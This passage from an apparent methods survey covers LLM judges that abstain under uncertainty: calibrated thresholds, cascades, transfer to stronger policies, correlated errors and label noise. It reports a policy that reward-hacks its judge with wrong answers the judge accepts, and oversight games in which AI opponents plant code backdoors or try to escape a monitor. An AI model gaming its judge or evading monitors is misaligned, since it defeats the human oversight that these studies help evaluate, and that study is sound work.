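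Much of the benefit of simulated annotators seems to come from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating particular people. When Jung and colleagues randomly assigned the choices in GPT-4-turbo's examples, the model's ECE was still only 0.113 and its AUROC was 0.705.

Experimenters with access to a model's weights can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right. The few relevant results are discouraging. Salem and colleagues could accept only 5% of Qwen3-4B's answers within their error limit when they used a linear probe, compared with 85% when they used the probability of the chosen option. Ling and colleagues measured the probability that Olmo-3-7B gave to "Unknown" at each layer and found that it barely distinguished the questions on which the model abstained needlessly from those it would have got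 wrong. A probe also needs labelled training answers, which the experimenter would have to keep fixed along with everything else.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

An experimenter who sets the threshold at 0.9 can expect 90% of the accepted verdicts to be right only if the judge is well calibrated. Jung and colleagues instead use labelled cases to choose a threshold that guarantees a limit on the error rate. In their experiments, a judge compares two responses, and its verdict counts as correct if it matches the choice of most human annotators.

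The procedure starts with a confidence score for each case. Suppose simulated annotators produce five probabilities that response A is better: 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6. Their average is 0.72, so the verdict is A and the confidence is 0.72.

The user then chooses two numbers. The risk tolerance, α, is the highest acceptable error rate among the verdicts the judge gives. The error level, δ, is the acceptable chance that the procedure will pick a threshold that breaks this limit. For each candidate threshold, Jung and colleagues count the calibration cases with at least that much confidence (n) and the wrong verdicts among them (k). They don't rely on the observed error rate, k ÷ n, because it may be low by luck. They calculate an upper bound instead:

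upper bound = the largest error rate R for which the probability of seeing k or fewer errors in n verdicts is at least δ.

They begin with a very high threshold and lower it step by step for as long as the upper bound stays at or below α. The last threshold to pass becomes the abstention rule. Statisticians call this fixed sequence testing, because the order of the tests is settled in advance. The following figures are invented, with both α and δ set to 0.10:

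| Threshold | Verdicts at or above it | Wrong verdicts | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 6.3% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 150 | 8 | 5.3% | 8.5% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 220 | 17 | 7.7% | 10.6% | Fail |

The judge will therefore abstain whenever its confidence is below 0.90. The threshold of 0.85 fails even though its observed error rate is under 10%, because 220 verdicts are too few to rule out a true rate slightly above the limit.

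The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration cases,

P(the verdict matches the human majority, given that confidence is at or above the threshold) ≥ 1 − α.

It limits selective risk but promises nothing about coverage.

To save money, Jung and colleagues arrange several judges in a cascade. Mistral-7B judges every case first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to GPT-3.5-turbo, and then to GPT-4-turbo if GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence is also too low. The cascade abstains only if all three judges fall below their thresholds. Jung and colleagues choose each judge's threshold using only the calibration cases that the earlier judges passed to it. They also divide δ by the number of judges, so that the chance of a bad threshold anywhere in the cascade is at most δ.

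They tested the cascade on summaries with 500 calibration cases, a target of 90% agreement and δ of 0.1. Across 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test cases, it reached the target 90.8% of the time, as the theory predicts, and gave a verdict on 55.7% of cases. GPT-4-turbo alone, with a threshold of 0.9 that assumed it was well calibrated, reached the target only 42% of the time. Choosing its threshold from the observed error rate, without the upper bound, succeeded 47.5% of the time.

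A cascade can hide a rise in abstention by one of its judges. If Mistral-7B passes more cases on as the policy improves, and GPT-4-turbo can still judge them, the abstention rate of the whole cascade stays flat. The experimenter should therefore report how often each judge passes a case on, as well as how often the cascade abstains.

The method works best if errors become steadily rarer as confidence rises. But in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that with GPT-4 as the judge, some groups of more confident verdicts agreed with people less often than less confident ones, and simulated annotators did not remove the problem. If errors cluster among the most confident verdicts, the sequence of tests stops early and the judge abstains on many cases it could have judged safely. Jin and colleagues propose training a small network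 to rank the verdicts instead.

### How a stronger policy breaks the guarantee

The proof assumes the calibration cases and the new cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. A case includes the answer as well as the question. Giving a stronger policy the same questions doesn't satisfy the assumption, because the stronger policy's answers differ.

Suppose a judge has at least 0.90 confidence in its verdicts on 600 of the weakest policy's 1,000 answers, and 30 of those verdicts (5%) are wrong. On the strongest policy, whose mistakes are less obvious, the judge reaches 0.90 on 700 of 1,000 answers, and 140 of those verdicts (20%) are wrong. With the threshold unchanged, the abstention rate falls from 40% to 30% and selective risk quadruples. The figures are invented, but they are consistent with the guarantee, which applies only to answers like the weakest policy's.

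If the stronger policy only produced the same kinds of answer in different proportions, the experimenter could reweight the calibration set to match. Reweighting doesn't help if answers given a confidence of 0.90 are now right at a different rate. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration on new cases without labels for some of them or assumptions about how they differ from the calibration set. Their proof uses two sets of answers that look identical to the judge, though 25% of the answers are right in one set and 75% in the other. Without labels, any method must assign both sets the same probability of being right, so it must be off by at least 25 percentage points on one of them.

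Jung and colleagues tested their guarantee on models absent from the calibration set. They randomly divided the chatbots in a collection of real conversations into two groups, calibrated the cascade on one group and tested it on the other. The cascade met its agreement target in more than 90% of 1,000 trials at every target level they tried. With a target of 85%, it gave verdicts on 55% of cases, compared with 63% when the same chatbots appeared in both sets. This is encouraging, but random division puts weak and strong chatbots in both groups, so the test does not show what happens when every calibration answer comes from a weaker model than every test answer.

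### Evidence on transfer

None of the relevant studies sets a judge's abstention threshold on a weak policy and then applies it to progressively stronger ones, but three test parts of the problem.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how the same judge performs on two policies, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judges read each policy's reasoning without its final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler summarised their performance with Youden's J, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one:

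| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 12B | J on Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The differences in mathematics could be due to chance, but those in biology are too large for that. On Gemma 3's biology answers, Mistral Large did little better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy of 55%, mainly because it rejected right answers. It accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's, while its error detection rates were similar (40% for Qwen and 35% for Gemma).

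Fiedler chose the two policies because they were about equally accurate, so the biology result shows that a judge's error rates can change greatly between policies of similar ability, not that capability affects those rates. In an abstention experiment, such a change between two neighbouring policies could look like an effect of the capability gap.

Fiedler also shows that correcting a judge's scores for one policy with error rates measured on another can make a comparison of the two less accurate. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral Large's pass rates put it 12.7 points behind. The usual correction divides the difference in pass rates by J, to reverse the shrinkage that Collot and colleagues described. With J measured only on Qwen's answers, the corrected difference was −33.0 points (95% confidence interval −49.3 to −19.4). This was further from the true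 difference than the uncorrected estimate, and it made Qwen look clearly better.

Measuring J separately for each policy did not fix the correction. The estimate was close to zero, but its interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points because dividing by a J near zero magnifies random error. A different method, which starts from each policy's accuracy on labelled answers and uses the judge only to refine it, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, although by 14.9 points. In mathematics, where J did not differ significantly between the policies, the shared correction still gave a difference of −8.9 points when the true difference was +0.3. Finding no significant difference in J is therefore not enough to justify reusing a calibration.

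Fiedler's judges had to give a verdict every time. Salem and colleagues tested directly whether abstention thresholds carry over, though for models that answer questions rather than judge answers. Their basic method resembles that of Jung and colleagues, with an error limit of 10% and δ of 0.05. They chose a threshold for Qwen3-4B on easy questions and applied it to hard ones. When they used a different model's confidence to decide which questions were hard, Qwen3-4B was wrong on 23.3% of the questions it answered, more than twice the limit.

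By contrast, when Qwen3-4B's own confidence determined which questions were hard, the model abstained on all the hard questions, and no errors got through. This was almost guaranteed, since "hard" now meant "low confidence". A threshold can therefore carry over when a new difficulty lowers the model's confidence, but it lets errors through when they become more common and confidence stays high. Zhou and colleagues found that errors by stronger solvers are harder to catch, which gives some reason to expect the second case with stronger policies, but their study did not measure confidence.

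A change in the proportions of easy and hard questions can be enough to break the error limit. Salem and colleagues also calibrated models on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the share of hard ones to half. They again used another model's confidence to define difficulty. The three models exceeded the error limit in 31% to 39% of trials, compared with 9% to 11% without the shift. The mix of right and wrong answers changes in a similar way across a series of policies unless the experimenter balances it.

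Afrin and Shihab studied judges, but they changed the task instead of the strength of the policy. They tested 13 judges on eight kinds of task, such as mathematics, summarisation and code, and fitted corrections to the judges' confidence on one task before applying them to another. Their corrections included temperature scaling and the more flexible Platt scaling, which can also shift all the scores up or down. In the main set of 448 transfers, they compared how often each correction left the judge's probabilities less accurate, by the Brier score, than no correction at all:

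| Correction | Fitted on another task | Fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |

The contrast that Afrin and Shihab emphasise, 34% against 9%, compares different corrections. Labels from the new task made only a small difference to how often temperature scaling did harm. The choice of correction mattered as much as the source of the labels, which suggests that simpler adjustments transfer better. The risk may be greater for better judges. Among four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose raw probabilities were more accurate, transferred Platt scaling did harm in 55% of cases.

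Afrin and Shihab found that the change in accuracy between the old answers and the new ones was a poor predictor of failed transfer. Its correlation with the effect of Platt scaling was 0.25 for answers from one policy and 0.09 for answers from another, and neither was clearly different from zero. They also devised a statistical test that can prove a transferred correction has failed, but it detected only 13% of the failures even with 1,024 labelled answers.

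They used two small policies, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and did not transfer corrections from one to the other. Given the three studies, it is unsafe to assume that a threshold will still work when the policy changes, but the studies do not show how quickly it would fail as policies improve.

### One threshold, or a new one for each policy

An experimenter can set the abstention threshold once, on the weakest policy's answers, or reset it for each policy using labels for that policy's answers, but the two designs test different things.

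| | Set once on the weakest policy | Reset for each policy |
|---|---|---|
| Held constant | The confidence required for a verdict | The limit on selective risk |
| Free to change | Abstention rate and selective risk | Threshold and abstention rate |
| Labels needed to set the rule | For the weakest policy only | For every policy |
| Question it can answer | Does abstention rise without help as the judge's accuracy falls? | How many verdicts can the judge still give within the error limit? |

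Using a single threshold for both policies matches the situation of an operator who has labels for an old policy but none for its successor, so it directly tests whether abstention works as a warning.

Resetting the threshold cannot test the warning, because the experimenter consults the answer key each time. When a judge makes more errors, the experimenter usually has to raise the threshold to stay within the limit, so abstention rises even if the judge's confidence has not fallen. A chart of this rise could easily mislead readers into thinking that the judge had recognised its own limits.

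The reset design is still useful for finding out why a single threshold failed. Suppose two judges each abstain on 20% of the weakest policy's answers and are wrong in 8% of their verdicts. On the strongest policy, with the same threshold, both abstain on 22% and are wrong in 21% of their verdicts, so these results don't distinguish the two judges. The experimenter then resets their thresholds to bring the error rate back to 8%. One judge reaches that rate at a threshold of 0.97, with 65% abstention, but the other can't reach it at any threshold and must abstain on everything. The first judge's confidence still helps to separate right verdicts from wrong ones, but its scale has drifted. The second judge's confidence no longer separates them well enough to meet the 8% limit.

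For any one policy, the old and new thresholds are two points on the same risk–coverage curve. Resetting the threshold changes how often the judge abstains but, unlike retraining the judge on newer answers, it cannot improve how the judge ranks its verdicts. Salem and colleagues found something similar with separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions, which kept errors within the limit far more reliably than a single threshold did. Most of the difference disappeared when they made the single threshold strict enough that the judge answered the same share of questions, so the benefit had come mainly from answering fewer questions.

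Resetting also requires many labels. With an error limit of 10% and δ of 0.05, no threshold can pass on fewer than 29 verdicts, even if all of them are right. An experimenter who wants the guarantee to hold for five policies at once can divide δ by five, and the minimum rises to 44. These are bare minimums. When Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Llama-3.1-8B from scratch on science questions, the share it could answer depended heavily on the number of labelled examples:

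| Labelled examples | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 250 | 68% |
| 500 | 70% |

The model was the same in every row, so if an experimenter had 500 labels for the weakest policy and 100 for the strongest, abstention would appear to rise for purely statistical reasons. Every policy therefore needs the same number of labelled answers. Labels from an older source are a poor substitute for new ones. When Salem and colleagues combined the 500 new examples with labelled questions from a different benchmark, the model answered 42% of the questions instead of 70%.

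Mistaken labels have a similar effect. Flipping 5% of the calibration labels at random reduced the share of questions that Qwen3-4B answered from 85% to 57%, and flipping 10% reduced it to 8.5%. A stronger policy's answers may be harder to label correctly. If so, a judge with a reset threshold would abstain on more of them even if it could assess them as well as before.

An experimenter who has stored a forced verdict and a confidence value for every answer can apply both designs to the same records. The calibration questions should be separate from the test questions, and the same for every policy, because two policies may make the same mistake on a question. A judge that abstains only by replying "cannot tell" has no threshold to reset, so only the fixed design can be used with it. Rewording its instructions to make it more cautious would create a different evaluator.

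## Choosing a series of increasingly capable policies

Every method of making policies more capable also changes other things about them. More capable policies write differently, learn from different data and make different mistakes, and a judge may respond to any of these differences.

### Ways to vary capability

Models of different sizes from one family, such as Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, usually have similar training data and style. Their types of error still differ, because larger models make fewer obvious slips. A family rarely has more than a few sizes, and models that share a family name can differ in more than size. For example, the Llama models that Zhou and colleagues used, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, came from three separate releases.

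Successive releases cover a wider range of ability and match what an operator faces when a developer replaces a model. But training data, answer length, formatting and method of reasoning can all change at once, and a newer model may have seen the test questions during training. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) grouped models by the half-year of their release. It used a language model's comparisons of newer and older models' solutions to predict how well the newer models would do on harder questions. Although all the solutions compared were correct, the predictions had about a fifth of the squared error of a baseline that ignored the solutions. A judge can therefore detect signs of a policy's strength in how it solves problems, and these signs might raise the judge's confidence even when the answer is wrong. The method also underestimated the first reasoning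 models, released in early 2025, when its reference models came from late 2024. A release that introduces a new kind of answer could likewise make the abstention curve jump out of proportion to the gain in ability.

Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. They share an architecture and most of their training data, and an experimenter can save as many as needed. However, later checkpoints are not always more capable. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a policy on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a smaller, fixed judge accepted its answer. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and peaked at about 72.6%, but its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising, because it was learning to produce wrong answers that the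 judge accepted. Late checkpoints from such a run would make the judge look worse for reasons other than the policy's capability. Rewarding the policy according to an answer key avoids this, and in the same study it raised peak accuracy to 77.3%. (Researchers dispute whether the judge's own ability or the capability gap determines how fast a policy learns to exploit its judge, which is the subject of *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026).)

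Finally, an experimenter can use one model and vary how much it computes before answering, which keeps the weights and training data the same. Wells and colleagues, whose work Kenton and colleagues discuss, weakened a policy by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words). A tight limit can cut a solution off halfway, producing an error that any judge could spot. Answer length also changes, unless the judge sees only a short final solution and none of the policy's reasoning.

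Running one series that varies model size and another that varies the reasoning budget helps separate the effect of capability from the effects of other things that change with it. If abstention rises in the same way in both series, differences in training data are unlikely to be the cause, because the training data stays the same when only the reasoning budget changes.

### Measuring the policy and the judge on one scale

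To quantify a capability gap, the experimenter has to measure the policy and the judge in the same units. The simplest measure is the pass rate, the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Zhou and colleagues estimated it from 64 attempts per question and measured the judges by having them solve the questions too.

Equal differences in pass rate do not represent equal differences in ability. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, while going from 89% to 99% multiplies them by 12. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by placing models and questions on a single scale. In its simplest form,

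probability of solving a question = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

A model has an even chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. Once experimenters know the questions' difficulties, they can compare models that answered different questions. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* kept each question's difficulty fixed from one half-year to the next to allow such comparisons.

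Zhou and colleagues found that, overall, judges' balanced accuracy at checking solutions rose almost linearly with their pass rate at solving problems, but on hard mathematics problems it levelled off at around 0.65. Two judges with very different solving ability may therefore be about equally poor at checking solutions to hard problems.

Ranking models by a general score takes less effort than testing each one on the experiment's task. Chatbot Arena, for example, publishes Elo ratings based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. But voters may reward a pleasant style, and a model can gain general ability without getting better at that task.

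### How general ability translates into oversight

Engels and colleagues modelled the relationship between general ability and skill at a particular task. They had 14 language models play games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent from getting away with something. Each model received two Elo scores per game, one as guard (G) and one as opponent (H), fitted so that

probability that the guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400)).

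Only the difference between scores matters. Adding 100 points to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged.

They then described each game-specific score as a function of general ability, g, for which they used Chatbot Arena ratings:

- If g is below a lower limit g₁, the score stays at a low plateau, because the model cannot do the task.
- Between g₁ and g₂, the score rises by α points for each point of general ability.
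- Above g₂, the score stays at a high plateau, because further ability no longer helps. Noughts and crosses is an example, since perfect players always draw.

The same gap in general ability can therefore lead to very different win rates. Suppose a guard and an opponent start out evenly matched, and the opponent then gains 400 points of general ability. If α is 0.5 for opponents, the gap in the game is 200 points and the guard wins 24% of the time. If α is 1.5, the gap is 600 points and the guard wins 3% of the time. If α is zero, the guard still wins half the time.

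Engels and colleagues found both plateaus in a simple counting game, for which the models wrote programs that played against each other. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed in four more realistic games if the opponent were 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | The guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one player who is secretly against them | 13.5% |
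| Debate | A judge picks the correct side after reading both debaters' arguments | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector spots a hidden flaw that a model has put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor prevents an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The estimates assume that the guard can use a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one, whenever this improves the odds. Even so, the result for debate is barely better than choosing a side at random. The models' ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so the figures for a 400-point gap come from extending the fitted lines and assuming that the trends don't plateau.

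The plateaus affect which policies to choose. If every policy is above g₂ for the task, their answers may be equally easy to judge despite their different general scores, in which case a flat abstention curve would be correct. If the judge is below g₁, it should abstain on nearly everything, even for the weakest policy. A pilot run can check that the policies' pass rates increase along the series and that the judge does better than chance on the weakest one.

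Win rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to the guard. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker opponents. An abstention experiment avoids this confusion by measuring error detection only on wrong answers.

The model leaves out abstention. Every game ends in a win or a loss, so a guard that guesses correctly scores the same as one that knows the answer. Counting an abstention as a draw, worth half a win, would not solve the problem, because the value of an abstention depends on who takes over the case and how well they judge it. Experimenters can use Elo as the horizontal axis of an abstention curve, but they still have to measure abstention, accuracy and confidence directly.

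### Separating capability from difficulty

The questions that stronger policies get wrong tend to be harder, so an apparent effect of capability may be an effect of difficulty. Suppose two policies answer the same 1,000 questions, half easy and half hard, and the judge treats both policies alike. When forced to give a verdict, it rejects 80% of wrong answers to easy questions and 40% of wrong answers to hard ones. When allowed to abstain, it does so on 10% of wrong answers to easy questions and 50% of wrong answers to hard ones.

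| | Weaker policy | Stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to easy questions | 200 | 10 |
| Wrong answers to hard questions | 300 | 90 |
| Error detection rate (forced verdicts) | 56% | 44% |
| Abstention rate on wrong answers | 34% | 46% |

With the stronger policy, error detection falls by 12 points and abstention rises by 12. The whole change comes from differences in which questions the two policies get wrong, not from the judge detecting that the stronger policy is harder to assess. The judge treats both policies alike.

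The size of this bias in practice is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues found that difficulty had no consistent effect on error detection. Abstention may be more sensitive to difficulty, since the models Ling and colleagues tested chose "Unknown" more often on questions with more steps.

Every policy has to get the same questions and, as the example shows, the wrong answers being compared also have to come from the same questions. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues measured error detection only on questions that every solver had got wrong at least once, and acceptance only on questions that every solver had got right at least once.

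Collecting wrong answers from strong policies requires several attempts per question, because these policies seldom fail. A policy that solves a question 95% of the time has a 34% chance of producing at least one wrong answer in 8 attempts and a 96% chance in 64. Each question should count equally in the averages, however many wrong answers the policy gave, so that the questions it fails most often don't dominate its results.

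This approach may leave few questions, and its results apply only to questions that even the strongest policy sometimes fails. An experimenter can instead match questions by difficulty. Zhou and colleagues defined a question's difficulty by the average pass rate of all their models and sorted the questions into four equal groups. An experimenter can compare policies within each group and give each group the same weight for every policy. In the example above, this would show that the judge's behaviour had not changed. Estimating difficulty with models outside the series is better, because a policy's own failures then don't affect which questions count as hard.

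### Mistakes that the policy and the judge share

A judge may also miss an error because it would have made the same one. In case studies, Zhou and colleagues found that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. The judge has a reason for doubt if its answer differs from the policy's, but if both reach the same wrong answer, the match gives it no reason to abstain and may make it more confident.

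As the policies in a series grow more capable, the judge can share a larger fraction of their mistakes, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose there are 48 questions on which the judge, a weak policy and a strong policy all give the same wrong answer. If the weak policy makes 400 mistakes in total, the judge shares 12% of them. If the strong policy makes only 100, the judge shares 48%. A judge that compared the strong policy's answers with its own would therefore find no disagreement on nearly half of that policy's mistakes.

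The 60% agreement in this example (48 out of 80) is realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models on a leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

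Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of similarity called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It allows for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For example, two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would both be right on 64% and would choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, for a total of 65.3%. If the two models actually agree on 86%, and each puts all its probability on one option, CAPA is (0.86 − 0.653) ÷ (1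 − 0.653), or about 0.60. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more than independent models would. Unlike a simple correlation of errors, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the answers of up to 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

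They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was steeper among models trained to follow instructions.

These comparisons were between models of similar ability, so they do not show that a fixed, weak judge shares more mistakes with stronger policies. The regressions by Kim, Garg and colleagues give mixed evidence. For a model one standard deviation less accurate than average, they imply that as the other model improves, agreement on wrong answers rises on one leaderboard but falls slightly on another. Shared mistakes are therefore a greater concern when the judge is nearly as strong as the policy. With a much weaker judge, the main problem may be that it cannot follow the solution. An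 experimenter can distinguish these cases by having the judge answer every question itself, then reporting how often it abstains on the policy's wrong answers, separately for those it also gave and those it did not.

### Judges from more than one family

If a Qwen judge abstains less on larger Qwen policies, the cause could be the policies' greater capability or their resemblance to the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favoured answers from their own family in all four families it tested. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by testing judges from two families on a series of policies from each, which gives four combinations. If capability is the cause, the effect should appear in all four. An effect that appears only when the judge and policy are from the same family probably comes from their similarity.

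Judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two responses, and the errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56. Across six leading models, pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. Adjusting for item difficulty made little difference. But the correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07, so varying the strength of the judges may add more independent evidence than varying the company.

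A larger panel does not remove the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The effective number of independent votes is

number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors).

The nine judges had a correlation of 0.391, which made them equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. A rule that abstains only when the panel disagrees would miss these errors.

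Repeated checks by one judge have the same weakness. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, proves that if a judge always accepts certain errors, extra checks cannot raise the reliability of accepted answers beyond a fixed limit. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right, and the judge always accepts these along with 10% of the wrong ones. At most 91% of the accepted answers will then be right, however many checks an answer has to pass. Because the judge would accept those errors every time, a confidence score based on repeated judgements would also be highest for them.

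An abstention experiment should use judges from at least two families and at least two levels of ability, and report each judge's curve separately. A majority vote would hide the differences between judges that help show whether capability or similarity is responsible for changes in abstention.

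## Task domains that supply reliable ground truth

An abstention experiment needs thousands of answers whose correctness the experimenter knows and the judge does not. A kind of task suits this purpose if it meets five conditions:

- The labels do not depend on the judge or on a similar model.
- They remain valid for the strongest policy's answers.
- They are cheap enough for thousands of answers.
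- Every policy, including the strongest, gives enough wrong answers to study.
- The judge cannot settle the matter with a trivial check.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics evaluation platform MathArena, shows the risk of using a model's marks as labels. Human reviewers gave Claude Opus 4.6's solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad 47.0% of the marks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave them 66.1%. Gemini gave its own solutions 85.7%, while the reviewers gave them 74.4%. If an experimenter took Gemini's marks as ground truth, a more careful judge would be counted as wrong whenever it caught a mistake that Gemini had missed.

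Tasks with answers that are trivial to check cause a different problem, because the judge would be equally accurate for every policy and would never need to abstain. For example, a judge can decide whether 8,051 equals 83 × 97 by multiplying, or check a program by running its hidden tests.

### Label errors at the top of the series

Even rare label errors matter when the policy is seldom wrong. Suppose a policy gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and 2% of the labels are wrong at random. Then 19 of the right answers and 49 of the 50 wrong ones are labeled "wrong". Of these 68 apparent mistakes, 28% are right answers.

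The next table repeats the calculation for a weaker policy and a stronger one, holding the judge's behavior fixed. When forced to give a verdict, the judge accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. When allowed to abstain, it abstains on 10% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones.

| | Policy right 50% of the time | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "wrong" answers that are really right | 2% | 28% | 67% |
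| Measured error detection rate (true rate 80%) | 79% | 59% | 30% |
| Measured abstention on wrong answers (true rate 40%) | 39% | 32% | 20% |

Label errors alone can make the judge appear to catch fewer mistakes, and abstain on fewer of them, as the policies improve. This false pattern looks like the most dangerous outcome an abstention experiment can find. Using equal numbers of "right" and "wrong" answers doesn't remove it, because the "wrong" group still contains the mislabelled answers.

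Faulty answer keys are worse than random errors, because a policy that consistently gives the right answer is marked wrong on every attempt. Selecting questions that the strongest policy sometimes fails therefore raises the share with faulty keys. If 20 of 1,000 questions have faulty keys and the policy fails at least once on 80 of the others, a fifth of the selected questions have faulty keys.

Faults in a benchmark can account for most of a model's apparent errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 250 questions, from four physics benchmarks, that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently got wrong on every attempt. In 143 cases the question or answer key was faulty, and in 95 the benchmark's grader had rejected a correct answer. The other 12 were real mistakes by the model.

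Correcting the labels takes fairly little work, because most of the errors are among the answers labelled "wrong". In the example with a 95% policy, experts would have to re-examine 68 answers, and only one wrong answer would remain among the 932 labelled "right". The experts should not see the judge's verdicts, because the labels would then no longer be independent of the judge.

### Short answers that a program can compare

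The answer to a contest mathematics problem is usually a number or an expression, so a program can compare thousands of answers with the key with very little computation. Such programs sometimes fail to recognise equal expressions. For example, GPT-5.6-Sol got no credit for giving the tension in a rope around three balls as P/(3√6), which equals the key, √6P/18. On the two benchmarks in the audit that compared answers by fixed rules, grader mistakes accounted for 88 of the 130 rejected questions. They accounted for only 4 of the 98 rejected on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, where a language model compared the answers. But 86 of those 98 had a faulty question or key, which a better grader could not fix.

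A program may also fail to find an answer because the policy puts it in an unexpected format. If weaker policies do this more often, the labels will be least accurate for the weakest policies. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) recorded judges' unreadable verdicts as missing instead of wrong. An experimenter can do the same with policies' answers and report the number missing for each policy.

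Wrong reasoning can also produce a right answer. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 32 questions on which a small model had reached the right answer only through faulty reasoning, and gave them to stronger models. The fault recurred in 4 of 29 solutions by GPT-5 and 12 of 25 by o4-mini. These rates are higher than on ordinary questions because the selection method favoured questions that tend to produce the fault.

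When a solution reaches the right final answer through bad reasoning, a judge that notices and rejects it, or abstains, will look mistaken. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested models on AIME, an American high-school contest, and found this fault more often in general models than in those specialised for mathematics, so its effect can vary between the models being evaluated. The experimenter should ask the judge only whether the final answer is right and have people check the reasoning in a sample of right answers. The error detection rate is safer because, if the answer key is correct, a wrong final answer always means the solution went wrong somewhere.

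Multiple-choice questions in science and law are just as easy to score, but policies can get some right by guessing. A policy that can solve 60% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest will score 70%, and a seventh of its correct answers will be guesses. If a policy can solve 95%, guesses make up only about 1% of its correct answers. A judge may reasonably abstain when a policy invents an argument for a lucky guess, but the abstention will look needless because the answer is correct. The judge may therefore seem to abstain needlessly more often on weaker policies. Asking for a written answer without giving options largely solves this problem.

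Answer keys can be unreliable here too. Ansari and colleagues cite an audit in which the research organisation FutureHouse concluded that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were probably wrong, though not all of that exam is multiple choice. In law, a correct key can become wrong when the law changes.

### Proofs, programs and tool use

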